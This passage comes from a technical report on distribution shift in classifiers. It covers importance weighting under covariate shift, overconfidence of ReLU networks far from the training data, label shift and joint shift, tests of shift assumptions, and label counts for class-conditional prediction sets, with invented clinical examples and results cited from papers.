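The ordinary fit is close for the two common groups but very wrong for old people. It predicts with 96% confidence that they are ill, although four in five are healthy. These confident errors make up 1.6% of source cases and 27% of target cases.

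The last column comes from importance weighting, which multiplies each training example's loss by w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Write L(x) for the model's average loss on inputs of type x. Covariate shift leaves L(x) unchanged, because it depends only on the model and on p(y|x). Then

$$\sum_x q(x)\,L(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,L(x)$$

The left side is the loss on the target, and the right side is a weighted average over source data. Estimating the weights takes target inputs but not their labels. In the clinic, each young or middle-aged patient gets a weight of 0.68 and each old patient a weight of 16.7. With these weights, the best compromise is to predict 40% for everyone. The confident errors disappear, and the average log loss on the target falls from 1.22 to 0.67. Accuracy on the target stays at 60%, because the weighted model now gets the middle-aged patients wrong.

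Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that with a large sample the best weight for a misspecified model is the ratio q(x)/p(x), while a correctly specified model is best fitted without weights. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) also defends the unweighted fit for correctly specified models. Gogolashvili and colleagues extended the result to kernel ridge regression, a family that runs from straight lines to very flexible curves. As data accumulate, the fitted function approaches the best approximation in the family, and the weights determine which approximation is best. If the family contains the true function, the fit approaches it whatever the weights. Flexible models should therefore be less affected by covariate shift, and Gogolashvili and colleagues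 say this agrees with earlier findings on very large models.

Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, tested several classifiers on the Adult dataset of census records. She drew training samples in which people under 30 were nine times as likely to appear as older people, then tested on the original mix. For logistic regression, the extra error from the biased sample shrank as the sample grew. For a soft-margin support vector machine, which looks for a wide gap between the classes but tolerates some violations, the extra error stayed steady. Naive Bayes, which assumes that features are independent within each class, got worse as the biased sample grew. Decision trees did well, which surprised her because the bias affects how a tree chooses its splits. She suggested that the class estimates at the ends of the branches may remain sound even when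 the splits are poor.

### Why the weights become unstable

Importance weighting has a high price where p(x) is small. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri relate its reliability to the variance of the weights, which in this report's notation is

$$\mathrm{Var}(w) = \sum_x \frac{q(x)^2}{p(x)} - 1$$

For the invented clinic, the variance of the weights is about 5. A common rule of thumb is to divide the sample size by one plus the variance, so 6,000 weighted patients carry about as much information as 1,000 unweighted ones. If old patients made up 0.2% of the source instead of 2%, the 6,000 would carry about as much information as 107 unweighted patients. The result would depend mostly on a dozen old patients, each with a weight of 167.

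The problem can be worse with continuous features. Cortes and colleagues consider a source and a target that are bell curves with the same centre, where the target is ten times as wide. Even though the centres match, a source point four standard deviations from the centre gets about 2,750 times as much weight as one at the centre, so a few extreme points dominate the fit. For bell curves, the variance of the weights is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's.

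They illustrated this with a two-dimensional problem in which the source and target distributions were both mixtures of two bell curves. When the standard deviation of the source curves was 0.75 times the target's, weighted training worked and the error settled fairly quickly. When it was 0.3 times the target's, the error stayed near 50% even with 5,000 training points and varied widely across 40 runs.

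A common remedy is to raise each weight to a power between 0, which gives ordinary training, and 1, which gives the full correction. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces this idea to Shimodaira as well, and *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) uses it to keep a few extreme ratios from inflating the variance. In the clinic, a power of one half would reduce the ratio between the largest and smallest weights from about 25 to 5, but leave some bias towards the source. Capping the weights also limits the extremes and leaves some bias. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that a well-chosen cap can speed up learning, while Cortes and colleagues warn that capping doesn't always help.

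The number of features also matters, because two distributions over many features can differ in many ways at once. *Stratified Learning* (2021) cites evidence that the variance of weighted estimates may rise sharply as features are added. In *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, Liu and Ziebart (2014) note that reweighting also leads to large estimation errors when selection bias is strong and labelled source data are limited. They propose a classifier designed for the worst case instead.

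Deep networks pose a different difficulty, because weighting the examples can lose its effect as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to separate cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but for most ratios the effect vanished after enough passes through the data. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test labels on average, and networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The likely reason is that a large network can fit every training example, so training involves no trade-off between errors on one class and errors on the other. A penalty on large parameters restored part of the effect, but the developer then has to guess how strong a penalty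 produces the right correction. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reached the same conclusion in a smaller replication.

Both studies weighted examples by class rather than by input, so they are only indirect evidence about covariate shift. The explanation should still apply, because it depends on the network's ability to fit every example, not on how the weights are set.

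### Confidence far from the training data

Weighting can't help where p(x) is zero, because there are no training examples to weight. The model extrapolates there, and how it does so depends on its architecture.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) analyses networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the score of class k is a linear function of the input x, v_k·x + a_k.

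Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, which moves it outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and come back to it, and since there are finitely many, the line eventually stays in one region for good. From then on, the confidence in the class k with the largest v_k·x is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k} e^{\,\alpha (v_l - v_k)\cdot x \;+\; a_l - a_k}}$$

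Every (v_l − v_k)·x is negative, so each term in the sum shrinks towards zero as α grows, and the confidence approaches 1. With two classes whose scores move apart by 0.2 per unit of α, the confidence is about 88% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 50. A temperature of 2 halves the gap between the scores, so the confidence still approaches 1, but α has to be twice as large to reach the same confidence.

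The theorem applies only to networks made of piecewise linear parts, which can include convolutional and residual layers. It also requires that no two classes have identical v in a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues expect any normally trained network to meet. The result holds for almost every direction, provided that inputs can grow without limit.

Confident predictions far from the training data can be correct. In one of Zadrozny's illustrations, the true p(y|x) is itself a logistic curve, so a fitted logistic regression correctly becomes more confident for inputs farther from the data. That confidence is a fault when the true relationship bends or levels off beyond the data, which the training set could not have revealed.

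Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they clipped the enlarged values to the valid range, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images. Noise belongs to none of the classes, so this experiment measures unwarranted confidence rather than errors.

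*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, by Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), reports a very different pattern. On eight datasets of images and text, predictions moved towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. For classifiers, the constant was close to the class proportions of the training set, which is the best guess without using the input. They traced this to the later layers. Unfamiliar inputs matched the directions those layers had learned to respond to less closely, so the signal weakened as it passed through the network, and the output came to depend mostly on terms that don't vary with the input. Inputs designed to mislead the model were an exception.

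The two results are compatible. Hein and colleagues scaled the input up without limit. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the kind of input, by rotating images, adding noise or replacing photographs with sketches, and their theory assumes inputs of bounded size. Drifting towards the class proportions makes a model cautious only when the classes are balanced. With ten equal classes, confidence falls towards 10%. But a pneumonia detector trained on data where 0.1% of patients are ill would drift towards 99.9% confidence that an unfamiliar X-ray shows a healthy patient.

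Hospital records are closer to the conditions of the theorem, because a measurement or typing error can be arbitrarily large. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, trained models to predict deaths in intensive care from 588 features. They then multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 across the test set and checked whether the models' uncertainty could be used to detect the corrupted records. For most models, detection was worse than chance and deteriorated as the multiplier grew, because the models were more certain about the corrupted records than about the real ones. Two of the methods that estimate uncertainty over a network's parameters did not show this pattern, nor did two methods that ignore the prediction task and measure how unusual a record is.

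### Attempts to limit far-away confidence

Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise images and on the most misleading images near them. On CIFAR-10, average confidence on such misleading noise dropped from 100% to 11%, and the error rate on real images didn't get worse. The theorem still applied to the new network, though the median multiplier needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3. On CIFAR-100, the multiplier didn't rise.

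Another approach takes account of uncertainty about the network's own parameters. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced the fixed weights of the last layer with a bell-shaped distribution around them. For two classes, this changes the log-odds from m to approximately

$$z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,v}}$$

where v is the variance of the log-odds under that distribution. Far from the data, m grows in proportion to distance and v in proportion to its square. Numerator and denominator then grow at the same rate, so z levels off and confidence stays below a limit less than 1. The predicted class never changes, because z always has the same sign as m.

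That limit can still be too high. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) added a term that makes the variance grow with the cube of distance. The denominator then outgrows the numerator, and confidence falls to one half, the lowest possible with two classes.

Some networks already limit their outputs through layer normalisation, which rescales their internal values to a standard size. Hein and colleagues' analysis does not cover these networks. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer of this kind keeps the expected output bounded however far the input lies from the data, while without one some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. In their experiments, the outputs of ordinary networks continued the trend at the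 edge of the data, while those of networks with the layer soon levelled off. The proof covers infinitely wide networks that learn to predict numbers by minimising squared error. Bounding a classifier's scores would stop its confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 1, but it would not make the model calibrated, since a score gap of 10 means 99.995% confidence.

### Selection bias as the usual source

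Covariate shift most often arises because some inputs were more likely than others to enter the training set. In the selection formula given earlier for p(x,y), s equals 1 for cases in the training set. Dividing that formula by p(x), and then by p(y), gives

$$p(y|x) = q(y|x)\,\frac{P(s=1|x,y)}{P(s=1|x)}, \qquad p(x|y) = q(x|y)\,\frac{P(s=1|x,y)}{P(s=1|y)}$$

The first fraction equals 1 when selection depends only on x, which gives covariate shift, and the second equals 1 when selection depends only on y, which gives label shift. When selection depends on both, neither fraction has to equal 1.

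When selection depends on x alone, the importance weight q(x)/p(x) equals P(s=1)/P(s=1|x), so anyone who knows the selection probabilities can calculate the weights directly. Zadrozny recommends using these weights to draw a corrected sample, both for training a classifier and for measuring its accuracy.

Whether selection depends on x alone is partly determined by what the developer records. Lenders, for instance, have repayment records only for people they lent to. Suppose half of the applicants at a given income impress the loan officer, and 5% of those would default, compared with 25% of the rest. The officer approves 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Among approved applicants, 7% default. A model given only income will be 93% confident of repayment at that income, but 85% of all applicants at that income would repay. If the bank records the officer's impression and gives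 it to the model, the model can learn the correct repayment rates of 95% and 75% for the two groups, and the shift becomes a covariate shift. For this reason Zadrozny advises including every variable that affected selection, even one with no direct effect on the outcome.

Sometimes the chance of selection is zero. Chung, Haas and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Unknown Examples For ML Model Generalization*, point to homeless people and undocumented immigrants, whom census takers struggle to reach, and to patients outside any health system that collects data. They use the overlap between data sources to estimate how many cases are missing. If many records appear in only one source, there are probably many more cases that appear in none. They then reweight nearby examples or generate artificial ones, which works only if the missing cases resemble the ones nearby.

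Unlabelled data can't show which kind of selection took place, and a wrong guess can create confident errors in a model that had none. For example, a model might correctly give younger patients a 1% chance of an illness and older patients a 10% chance. Suppose the share of older patients rises from 50% in the source to 90% in the target. If this is covariate shift, prevalence has risen from 5.5% to 9.1%, and the model's probabilities are all still correct.

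An analyst who assumes label shift must attribute the increase in older patients to more illness. In the source, 91% of sick patients and 48% of healthy ones were older, so for 90% of the target population to be older, about 98% would have to be sick. Expectation maximization would converge to that figure, and the standard correction would then raise an older patient's chance of illness from 10% to 99%. The patients' ages fit both this explanation and a change in the age mix alone perfectly. To choose between them, the analyst needs some labels from the target population or knowledge of how the patients came to be in it.

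## When the inputs within a class change as well

Knowing how patients came to be in the target population often means knowing about causes. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) distinguish two directions of prediction. A model that predicts a crop's yield from rainfall works in the causal direction, from cause to effect. A model that infers a disease from its symptoms works in the anticausal direction, from effect to cause. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism by which causes produce effects doesn't depend on how common each cause is.

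Diseases cause symptoms, so when a model predicts disease from symptoms, the causal mechanism is p(x|y) and label shift is the natural assumption. When a model predicts crop yields from rainfall, the mechanism is p(y|x), which suggests covariate shift.

The argument covers changes in how often a cause occurs, but other things often change at the same time. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the COVID-19 epidemic, when the share of positive cases changed along with treatment protocols, the ages of infected people and the genetic makeup of the virus.

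### A class is a mixture of subgroups

Even if the mechanism stays the same, p(x|y) can change, because most classes contain several subgroups g:

$$p(x|y) = \sum_{g} p(g|y)\,p(x|g,y)$$

The causal argument supports a constant p(x|g,y), such as the distribution of symptoms among older people with pneumonia, but not a constant p(g|y), such as the share of pneumonia patients who are old. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025) stress in *A generalized approach to label shift* that a change in the patients' age mix can therefore violate the label shift assumption even when the disease causes the symptoms.

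In an invented example, pneumonia causes fever in 90% of younger patients and 40% of older ones, and 10% of people without pneumonia have a fever, whatever their age. In the source, 80% of pneumonia patients are young, so 80% of all pneumonia patients have a fever. In the target, only 20% of pneumonia patients are young, so 50% of all pneumonia patients have a fever.

Now suppose that 10% of people have pneumonia in both populations and that a detector relies on fever alone. The share of people with a fever falls from 17% to 14%. Black-box shift estimation uses the source error rates, so it estimates that the prevalence of pneumonia has fallen to (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 5.7%. The label shift correction then lowers the probability of pneumonia for a person without a fever from 2.4% to 1.3%. The true probability has risen to 5.8%, so the correction has made an overconfident prediction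 worse.

The white dogs missing from the cat-and-dog classifier's training data are an extreme case, in which a subgroup's share rises from zero. Developers can also break the assumption by adding artificial examples to a rare class, if those examples have a different distribution from real ones. The subgroups that matter may be ones that nobody has recorded.

### When both conditional distributions stay constant

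If p(x|y) is constant, the probability of each pairing of an input with a class changes by the factor q(y)/p(y). If p(y|x) is constant, it changes by the factor q(x)/p(x). When both are constant, the two factors must agree for every pairing that occurs in the source:

q(y)/p(y) = q(x)/p(x) whenever p(x,y) > 0

An input that could belong to either of two classes has only one value of q(x)/p(x), so both classes must have grown or shrunk by the same factor. If another input could belong to one of these classes or to a third, the third class has the same factor. If such inputs link all the classes, every class has the same factor. The class proportions must sum to one, so the factor is 1 and nothing has shifted.

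A real shift can therefore leave both p(x|y) and p(y|x) unchanged only if the classes and inputs split into disconnected blocks. In a set of photographs of cats, dogs, vans and trucks, for example, a picture might be ambiguous between a cat and a dog, or between a van and a truck, but never between an animal and a vehicle. The share of animals could then rise from 50% to 80% without changing either conditional distribution, as long as the ratios of cats to dogs and of vans to trucks stay the same.

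*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) also notes that the usual definitions of label shift and covariate shift overlap. Shifts that meet both definitions do not harm a model that has learned p(y|x), because the label shift correction multiplies the probability of every plausible class by the same number, leaving the predictions unchanged.

If there are only two classes and the blocks are disconnected, the input always determines the class, which is true of few medical measurements. When the input doesn't always determine the class and the data shift, at most one of the two assumptions can hold exactly.

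### The same inputs with different errors

Suppose a blood marker can be low, medium or high, and a model learns the correct probabilities from 1,000 people, half of them sick. It classifies people with low readings as healthy and people with high readings as sick, both with 94% confidence, and gives even odds for medium readings. The table compares two explanations for a new sample of 1,000 people.

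| Marker | Source: sick | Source: healthy | Target: all people | Target: sick under label shift | Target: sick under joint shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25 | 400 | 650 | 10 | 170 |
| Medium | 75 | 75 | 150 | 30 | 60 |
| High | 400 | 25 | 200 | 160 | 170 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 200 | 400 |

Under label shift, the illness has become rarer and nothing else has changed. Under joint shift, a milder form that often leaves the marker low has spread, while the range of readings in healthy people is the same as before. The target readings are identical in both cases.

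The model is at least 90% confident about 850 of the 1,000 people. Of those predictions, 50 are wrong under label shift and 200 under joint shift. Correcting for label shift makes matters worse if the shift is actually joint. The readings fit a prevalence of 20% perfectly, and the correction raises the model's confidence that people with low readings are healthy from 94% to 98.5%, although only 74% of them are healthy under joint shift.

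Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, give a more general version of the argument. If source and target have the same distribution of inputs, any estimate of a model's accuracy based on inputs alone must be the same for both. But the target labels for those inputs could be anything, so the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong. Collecting more unlabelled data doesn't help, because it only improves the estimate of the input distribution q(x).

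In the invented case, a few labels would be enough to tell label shift from joint shift. If doctors examined 20 people with low readings, they would most likely find nobody sick under label shift and about five sick people under joint shift. The chance of finding nobody sick under joint shift is about 0.2%.

### What a test for label shift can reject

Some tests described as tests for "label shift" assume that p(x|y) stays the same. Lipton and colleagues' detection test checks whether the class proportions have changed, given that p(x|y) has not. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) relies on the same condition. If p(x|y) is fixed, any change in p(x) must come from a change in p(y), so easily collected unlabelled inputs provide evidence about labels that are harder to obtain.

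One of their applications is the evaluation of language models, where few answers have been judged by humans but many have been judged by another model. Assuming label shift here means assuming that the judging model makes the same kinds of mistakes about a new model's answers as about the old one's. If the new model's wrong answers are more persuasive, the test could wrongly show an improvement.

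Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, test the assumption itself. Let s be a model's score. Under label shift, the target scores must be a mixture of the scores in the two source classes, for some prevalence θ between 0 and 1:

q(s) = θ p(s|y=1) + (1 − θ) p(s|y=0)

The test finds the θ that gives the closest match, then compares the remaining mismatch with the mismatch in simulated data for which the assumption holds. It checks only the distribution of scores within each class, not all of p(x|y), but prevalence can be estimated from the scores as long as those distributions stay the same.

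In the marker example, 15% of readings are medium in each source class, so any mixture of the two classes also has 15%. If 25% of the target readings were medium, no prevalence could explain it, and a test with a large enough sample would reject the assumption that class-conditional inputs stay the same. The joint shift in the table passes the test because its readings match θ = 0.2 exactly.

Vaz and colleagues describe a more drastic failure. In one of their simulations, source scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for negatives and on 2 for positives. In the target, the curve for positives stays the same, but the curve for negatives shifts. When its centre reaches 2, target scores have the same distribution as those of source positives, and the test loses its power to reject label shift. Label shift with a prevalence of 100% then fits the data perfectly, although the true prevalence is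 60%.

Testing whether the inputs within each class have stayed the same also requires more detail than the predicted label. With two classes, black-box shift estimation has two equations and two unknowns, so any share of flagged cases between the false positive rate and the true positive rate matches some prevalence exactly. A share in that range can't show whether the inputs within a class have changed.

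Labelled target cases make a direct test possible. Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, measure the total shift by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the target joint distribution from the source one, and split it in two ways:

total = shift in p(y) + shift in p(x|y) = shift in p(x) + shift in p(y|x)

In the marker example, the total is 0.193 under label shift, all from p(y), and 0.276 under joint shift, of which 0.256 comes from p(x|y). To estimate the total from data, Polo and colleagues train a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. They then shuffle the source and target tags among cases of the same class. If p(x|y) is constant, the tags are unrelated to the inputs within each class, so the real data should look like the shuffled data.

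Polo and colleagues applied the method to credit records of Brazilian consumers from August 2019 to May 2020, where the label was whether a person would soon pay a debt late. The inputs within each class drifted from the start, so label shift was a poor assumption even before the pandemic. From February 2020, changes in p(y) and p(y|x) made up a larger share of the total shift. They suspect this was because of measures to help borrowers, such as longer payment periods.

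They also mixed handwritten digits from a second collection, USPS, into MNIST, until half the images came from USPS. The test detected changes in p(x) and p(x|y) but not in p(y) or p(y|x). The USPS digits looked different but were still recognisable as the same digits, which is covariate shift. Importance weighting improved the predictions of a logistic regression.

### The price of reliable prediction sets

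In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) work out how many labels are needed to make up for the missing information when a model returns prediction sets. They require class-conditional coverage, meaning that the sets contain the true label at the chosen rate, 1 − α, within each class. Marginal coverage averages over all cases, so good results on common classes can hide failures on a rare one.

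For each input x and class c, a score s(x,c) measures how badly the class fits, for example one minus the model's probability for that class. The prediction set contains every class whose score is no higher than that class's threshold. The lowest threshold that covers 90% of a class's target cases is the 90th percentile of their scores. Under label shift, the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, so thresholds from labelled source data remain correct.

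Han and colleagues prove that under unrestricted joint shift, no method can always find these thresholds without target labels. They compare two target distributions with identical inputs. In region B of feature space, class c is equally common under both. In region A, no inputs belong to class c under the first distribution, but all do under the second. The model scores class c as implausible throughout A, so a threshold chosen to suit only B excludes class c in A.

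A method without target labels receives the same data in both cases, so it must return the same sets. Let m be the share of all inputs that lie in A, and let θ be the share of class c's cases that lie in A under the second distribution. To cover class c under that distribution, the method must include c in the sets for at least (θ − α)/θ of the inputs in A. Under the first distribution, these inclusions are all useless and add at least m(θ − α)/θ labels to the average set.

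Suppose A contains 30% of all inputs and the cases of class c in B make up another 10%, so θ is 0.75. For 90% coverage, the method has to include c in 87% of the sets in A, which adds 0.26 labels to the average set. Listing every label in every set would guarantee coverage but give the user no information.

The proof doesn't rule out label-free guarantees under label shift, covariate shift or any other assumption that ties the target to the source. It also doesn't show that source thresholds fail on any particular shift. Han and colleagues checked one favourable case by simulating pure label shift with 10 and 60 classes. With a separate source threshold for each class, coverage of the worst class was between 88.7% and 89.2%, close to the intended 90%. When they instead weighted source cases by q(x)/p(x), as for covariate shift, coverage of the worst class fell to between 79.9% and 86.5%.

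#### How many target labels are enough

With labelled target cases, one can estimate the thresholds directly. To get all K thresholds within a tolerance ε takes on the order of

K log K / ε²

labels, if the scores are not too sparse near the thresholds. Han and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no method can beat this order if it fixes the number of labels per class in advance. They make no such claim for methods that choose which cases to label as they go.

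The factor 1/ε² means that halving the tolerance takes four times as many labels. The factor K appears because each class has its own threshold, and the logarithm appears because all the estimates must be accurate at once. The chance of a bad estimate for one class shrinks exponentially as its labels increase, so the labels per class need to grow only with log K to keep the overall chance of failure constant. Going from 10 classes to 100 roughly doubles the labels needed per class and multiplies the total by about 20.

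Their procedure sorts the target scores in each class and sets the threshold at a score high enough that it is unlikely to be too low. If a class has too few labels, no observed score is high enough, and the procedure adds the class to every set. With 60 classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence that every threshold is valid, each class needs at least 74 labels to avoid this.

Rare classes make the labels harder to collect. In a simulation with 345 classes, each class needed 91 labels, for a total of 31,395. Han and colleagues drew that many cases at random from a population whose most common class was ten times as common as its rarest. On average, 59% of the classes had fewer than 91 labels.

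#### Coverage under real shifts

Han and colleagues compared a single source threshold for all classes with a separate one for each class. They tested action-recognition models on recordings of new people and on recordings from a different sensor, and CLIP on three sets of images. In each pair of figures below, the single threshold comes first. The intended coverage is 0.90.

| Source and target | Classes | Marginal coverage | Coverage of worst class | Labels per set |
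|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, new people | 60 | 0.881 / 0.881 | 0.699 / 0.772 | 3.85 / 4.74 |
| Actions, different sensor | 5 | 0.501 / 0.494 | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.72 / 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100, clean to noisy | 100 | 0.838 / 0.824 | 0.387 / 0.669 | 2.56 / 3.61 |
| Office-Home, clip art to photos | 65 | 0.981 / 0.974 | 0.192 / 0.864 | 1.56 / 3.31 |
| DomainNet, sketches to photos | 345 | 0.972 / 0.945 | 0.456 / 0.617 | 4.88 / 13.93 |

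On Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, the single threshold gave a marginal coverage of 0.981 but a coverage of only 0.192 for the worst class. About four in five of that class's prediction sets left out the true label, and a short set that does so is much like a confident error. This is stronger evidence that averages can hide a poorly covered class than that target labels are needed, because separate source thresholds raised the worst class's coverage to 0.864, although the sets became twice as large.

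With the different sensor, source labels did not help. Coverage of the worst class stayed near zero, and the sets held fewer than one label on average, so at least a quarter were empty. Han and colleagues consider this a plausible case of joint shift but note that the mechanism can't be identified from the failure alone. On DomainNet, separate thresholds helped the worst class but lowered average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes from 0.869 to 0.780.

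Thresholds based on a few target labels can be worse than thresholds based on many source labels. In a further test on new people, thresholds based on about 334 source cases per class gave the weakest tenth of classes an average coverage of 0.793. Thresholds based on 19 target cases per class gave 0.757 and produced larger sets. The target thresholds overtook the source thresholds at about 42 cases per class.

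### Weaker assumptions than label shift

Several assumptions between label shift and unrestricted joint shift let p(x|y) change in limited ways. In the table, z stands for a few features, such as age or location, and r stands for features that a network has learned.

| Assumption | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|
| Label shift | The distribution of inputs within each class |
| Sparse joint shift | The distribution of the other features, given the class and z, where z is unknown |
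| Conditional probability shift | The distribution of the other features, given the class and z, where the user chooses z |
| General conditional shift | The likelihood ratio between any two classes |
| Generalised label shift | The distribution of r within each class |

Chen and colleagues proposed sparse joint shift, in which the class and a few features change together, but the distribution of the other features given these stays the same. In their example, a model predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years later, departures have risen in some states and fallen in others, but customers who leave in a given state look the same as before. Their algorithm, SEES, searches for weights that depend only on the class and a few features and that make the source inputs match the target inputs. It uses these weights to estimate the model's accuracy on the target and identify which features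 shifted.

The answer is unique only if the remaining features differ enough from class to class, which can't be guaranteed when more than half of the features may shift. If every feature may shift, the assumption rules out no shifts. On real datasets with natural shifts, SEES cut the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches.

For conditional probability shift, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk derive a correction that looks like the one for label shift but uses class proportions within each group z:

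$$q(y|x,z) = \frac{p(y|x,z)\,q(y|z)/p(y|z)}{\sum_{j} p(j|x,z)\,q(j|z)/p(j|z)}$$

In their example, the prevalence of a disease falls from 20% to 10% among people aged 40 or under and rises from 40% to 50% among older people. If the age groups are equally large, overall prevalence stays at 30%, so a label shift method that estimates it accurately makes no adjustment. By the formula, a score of 50% should become 60% for an older patient and 31% for a younger one.

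The formula doesn't contain the sizes of the age groups, so if only those sizes change, a model that already takes age into account needs no correction. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk estimate q(y|z) with a version of expectation maximization. On hospital records from the MIMIC database, their method had higher balanced accuracy than methods for label shift, especially when the proportions changed within groups but not overall.

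*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (Lang and Liu, 2025) proposes general conditional shift, in which the inputs can change in every class as long as the ratio q(x|y)/p(x|y) is the same function h(x) for all classes. For example, a less precise test might make medium marker readings three times as common among both sick and healthy people, while low and high readings become less common in proportion. Given enough data, a statistical test would reject label shift because 45% of the readings are now medium. But a low reading is still 16 times as likely for a healthy person as for a sick one. The factor h(x) cancels out of the formula for q(y|x), so the usual correction still works once one knows the new class proportions.

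Lang and Liu prove that unlabelled target data can determine those proportions if no class's input distribution is a weighted combination of the others. The milder illness in the earlier table violates their assumption because it made low readings more common only among sick people. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, examines two related assumptions for estimating the class proportions, sparse joint shift and factorizable joint shift.

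Generalised label shift assumes that the distribution of learned features, rather than raw inputs, stays the same within each class. Photographs and drawings of dogs differ in their pixels, but a network might represent both in the same way. Such features are difficult to find without target labels. A common approach is to train a network so that the overall distribution of features matches between source and target. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (Luo and Ren, 2024) proves that when the class proportions differ, the feature distributions can't match both overall and within each class, unless the distribution for one class is a combination of those for the others.

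If half of the source cases and 20% of the target cases are positive, and the features have the same overall distribution in both, any classifier that uses only those features will label the same share of cases positive in each. Its source and target error rates must then add up to at least 30 percentage points.

### Adapting models when proportions and appearance both change

RLSbench, a 2023 benchmark by Garg and colleagues, tested adaptation methods under what they call relaxed label shift, where the class proportions can change freely and the inputs within each class change to a limited extent. Its 14 datasets contain images, text and tables, including satellite photographs, tumour slides from different hospitals and patient records from different periods. These datasets provide 56 pairs of source and target data with natural differences in p(x|y).

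The class proportions in these datasets hardly differed, so Garg and colleagues resampled the targets to shift the proportions at four levels of severity, and also included a version with the original proportions. They made two random draws at each setting, for a total of 560 pairs. They trained more than 30,000 models and compared 13 methods. Some methods make source and target features match, some train the model on its own predictions for target inputs, and others adjust a few parameters of an already trained model.

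When the proportions changed little, these methods often beat a model trained only on source data. Under the most severe changes to image datasets, all of them did worse than that model except Noisy Student, which trains on its own predictions. Methods designed for relaxed label shift often failed as well.

Garg and colleagues then added two steps to each method. During training, they balanced the classes in both datasets, using the model's predictions in place of the missing target labels. After training, they estimated the target proportions and rescaled the model's outputs. The two steps often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the class proportions changed a lot, and had an effect of under half a point when the proportions didn't change.

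The estimators in the second step assume label shift, which these datasets violate by design. The estimators still helped, so a moderate violation doesn't make the correction worthless. It is unclear how large the violation can be before they stop helping. Garg and colleagues found that success depended on how p(x|y) had changed, but they had no mathematical explanation for this.

No method was best on all three types of data. With the two steps added, FixMatch, another method that trains on its own predictions, did best on images, and a feature-matching method did best on tables. On text, the source-only model with rescaled outputs did best. Garg and colleagues used source data to decide when to stop training, as a developer without target labels must. Compared with using target labels, this changed accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 on tables.

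RLSbench provides limited evidence about confident errors for two reasons. Garg and colleagues scored the classifiers by accuracy, so a method could rise in the ranking while its remaining errors became more confident. They also varied the class proportions independently of the inputs within each class. In an epidemic, the two can change together, for example when a new variant makes a disease both more common and milder.

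## Experiments on class imbalance and resampling

Garg and colleagues resampled their target data to change the class proportions. Many developers instead resample their training data when one class is rare, because they worry that a model will ignore that class. They add or remove cases until the classes are the same size, so the class proportions differ between training and use.

A developer who rebalances a training set knows the exact size of the shift this creates and can hold everything else fixed. Comparing a model trained on the rebalanced data with one trained on the original data is therefore a controlled experiment on label shift, as long as the rebalancing doesn't change p(x|y).

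### Three ways to rebalance a training set

Random undersampling keeps every case of the rare class, called the minority class, and discards majority cases at random. Random oversampling keeps all the data and adds copies of randomly chosen minority cases. SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, invents new minority cases. It takes a real minority case x_i, picks one of its nearest neighbours x_j in the same class, usually from the closest five, and puts a new case at a random point on the line between them:

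$$x_{new} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

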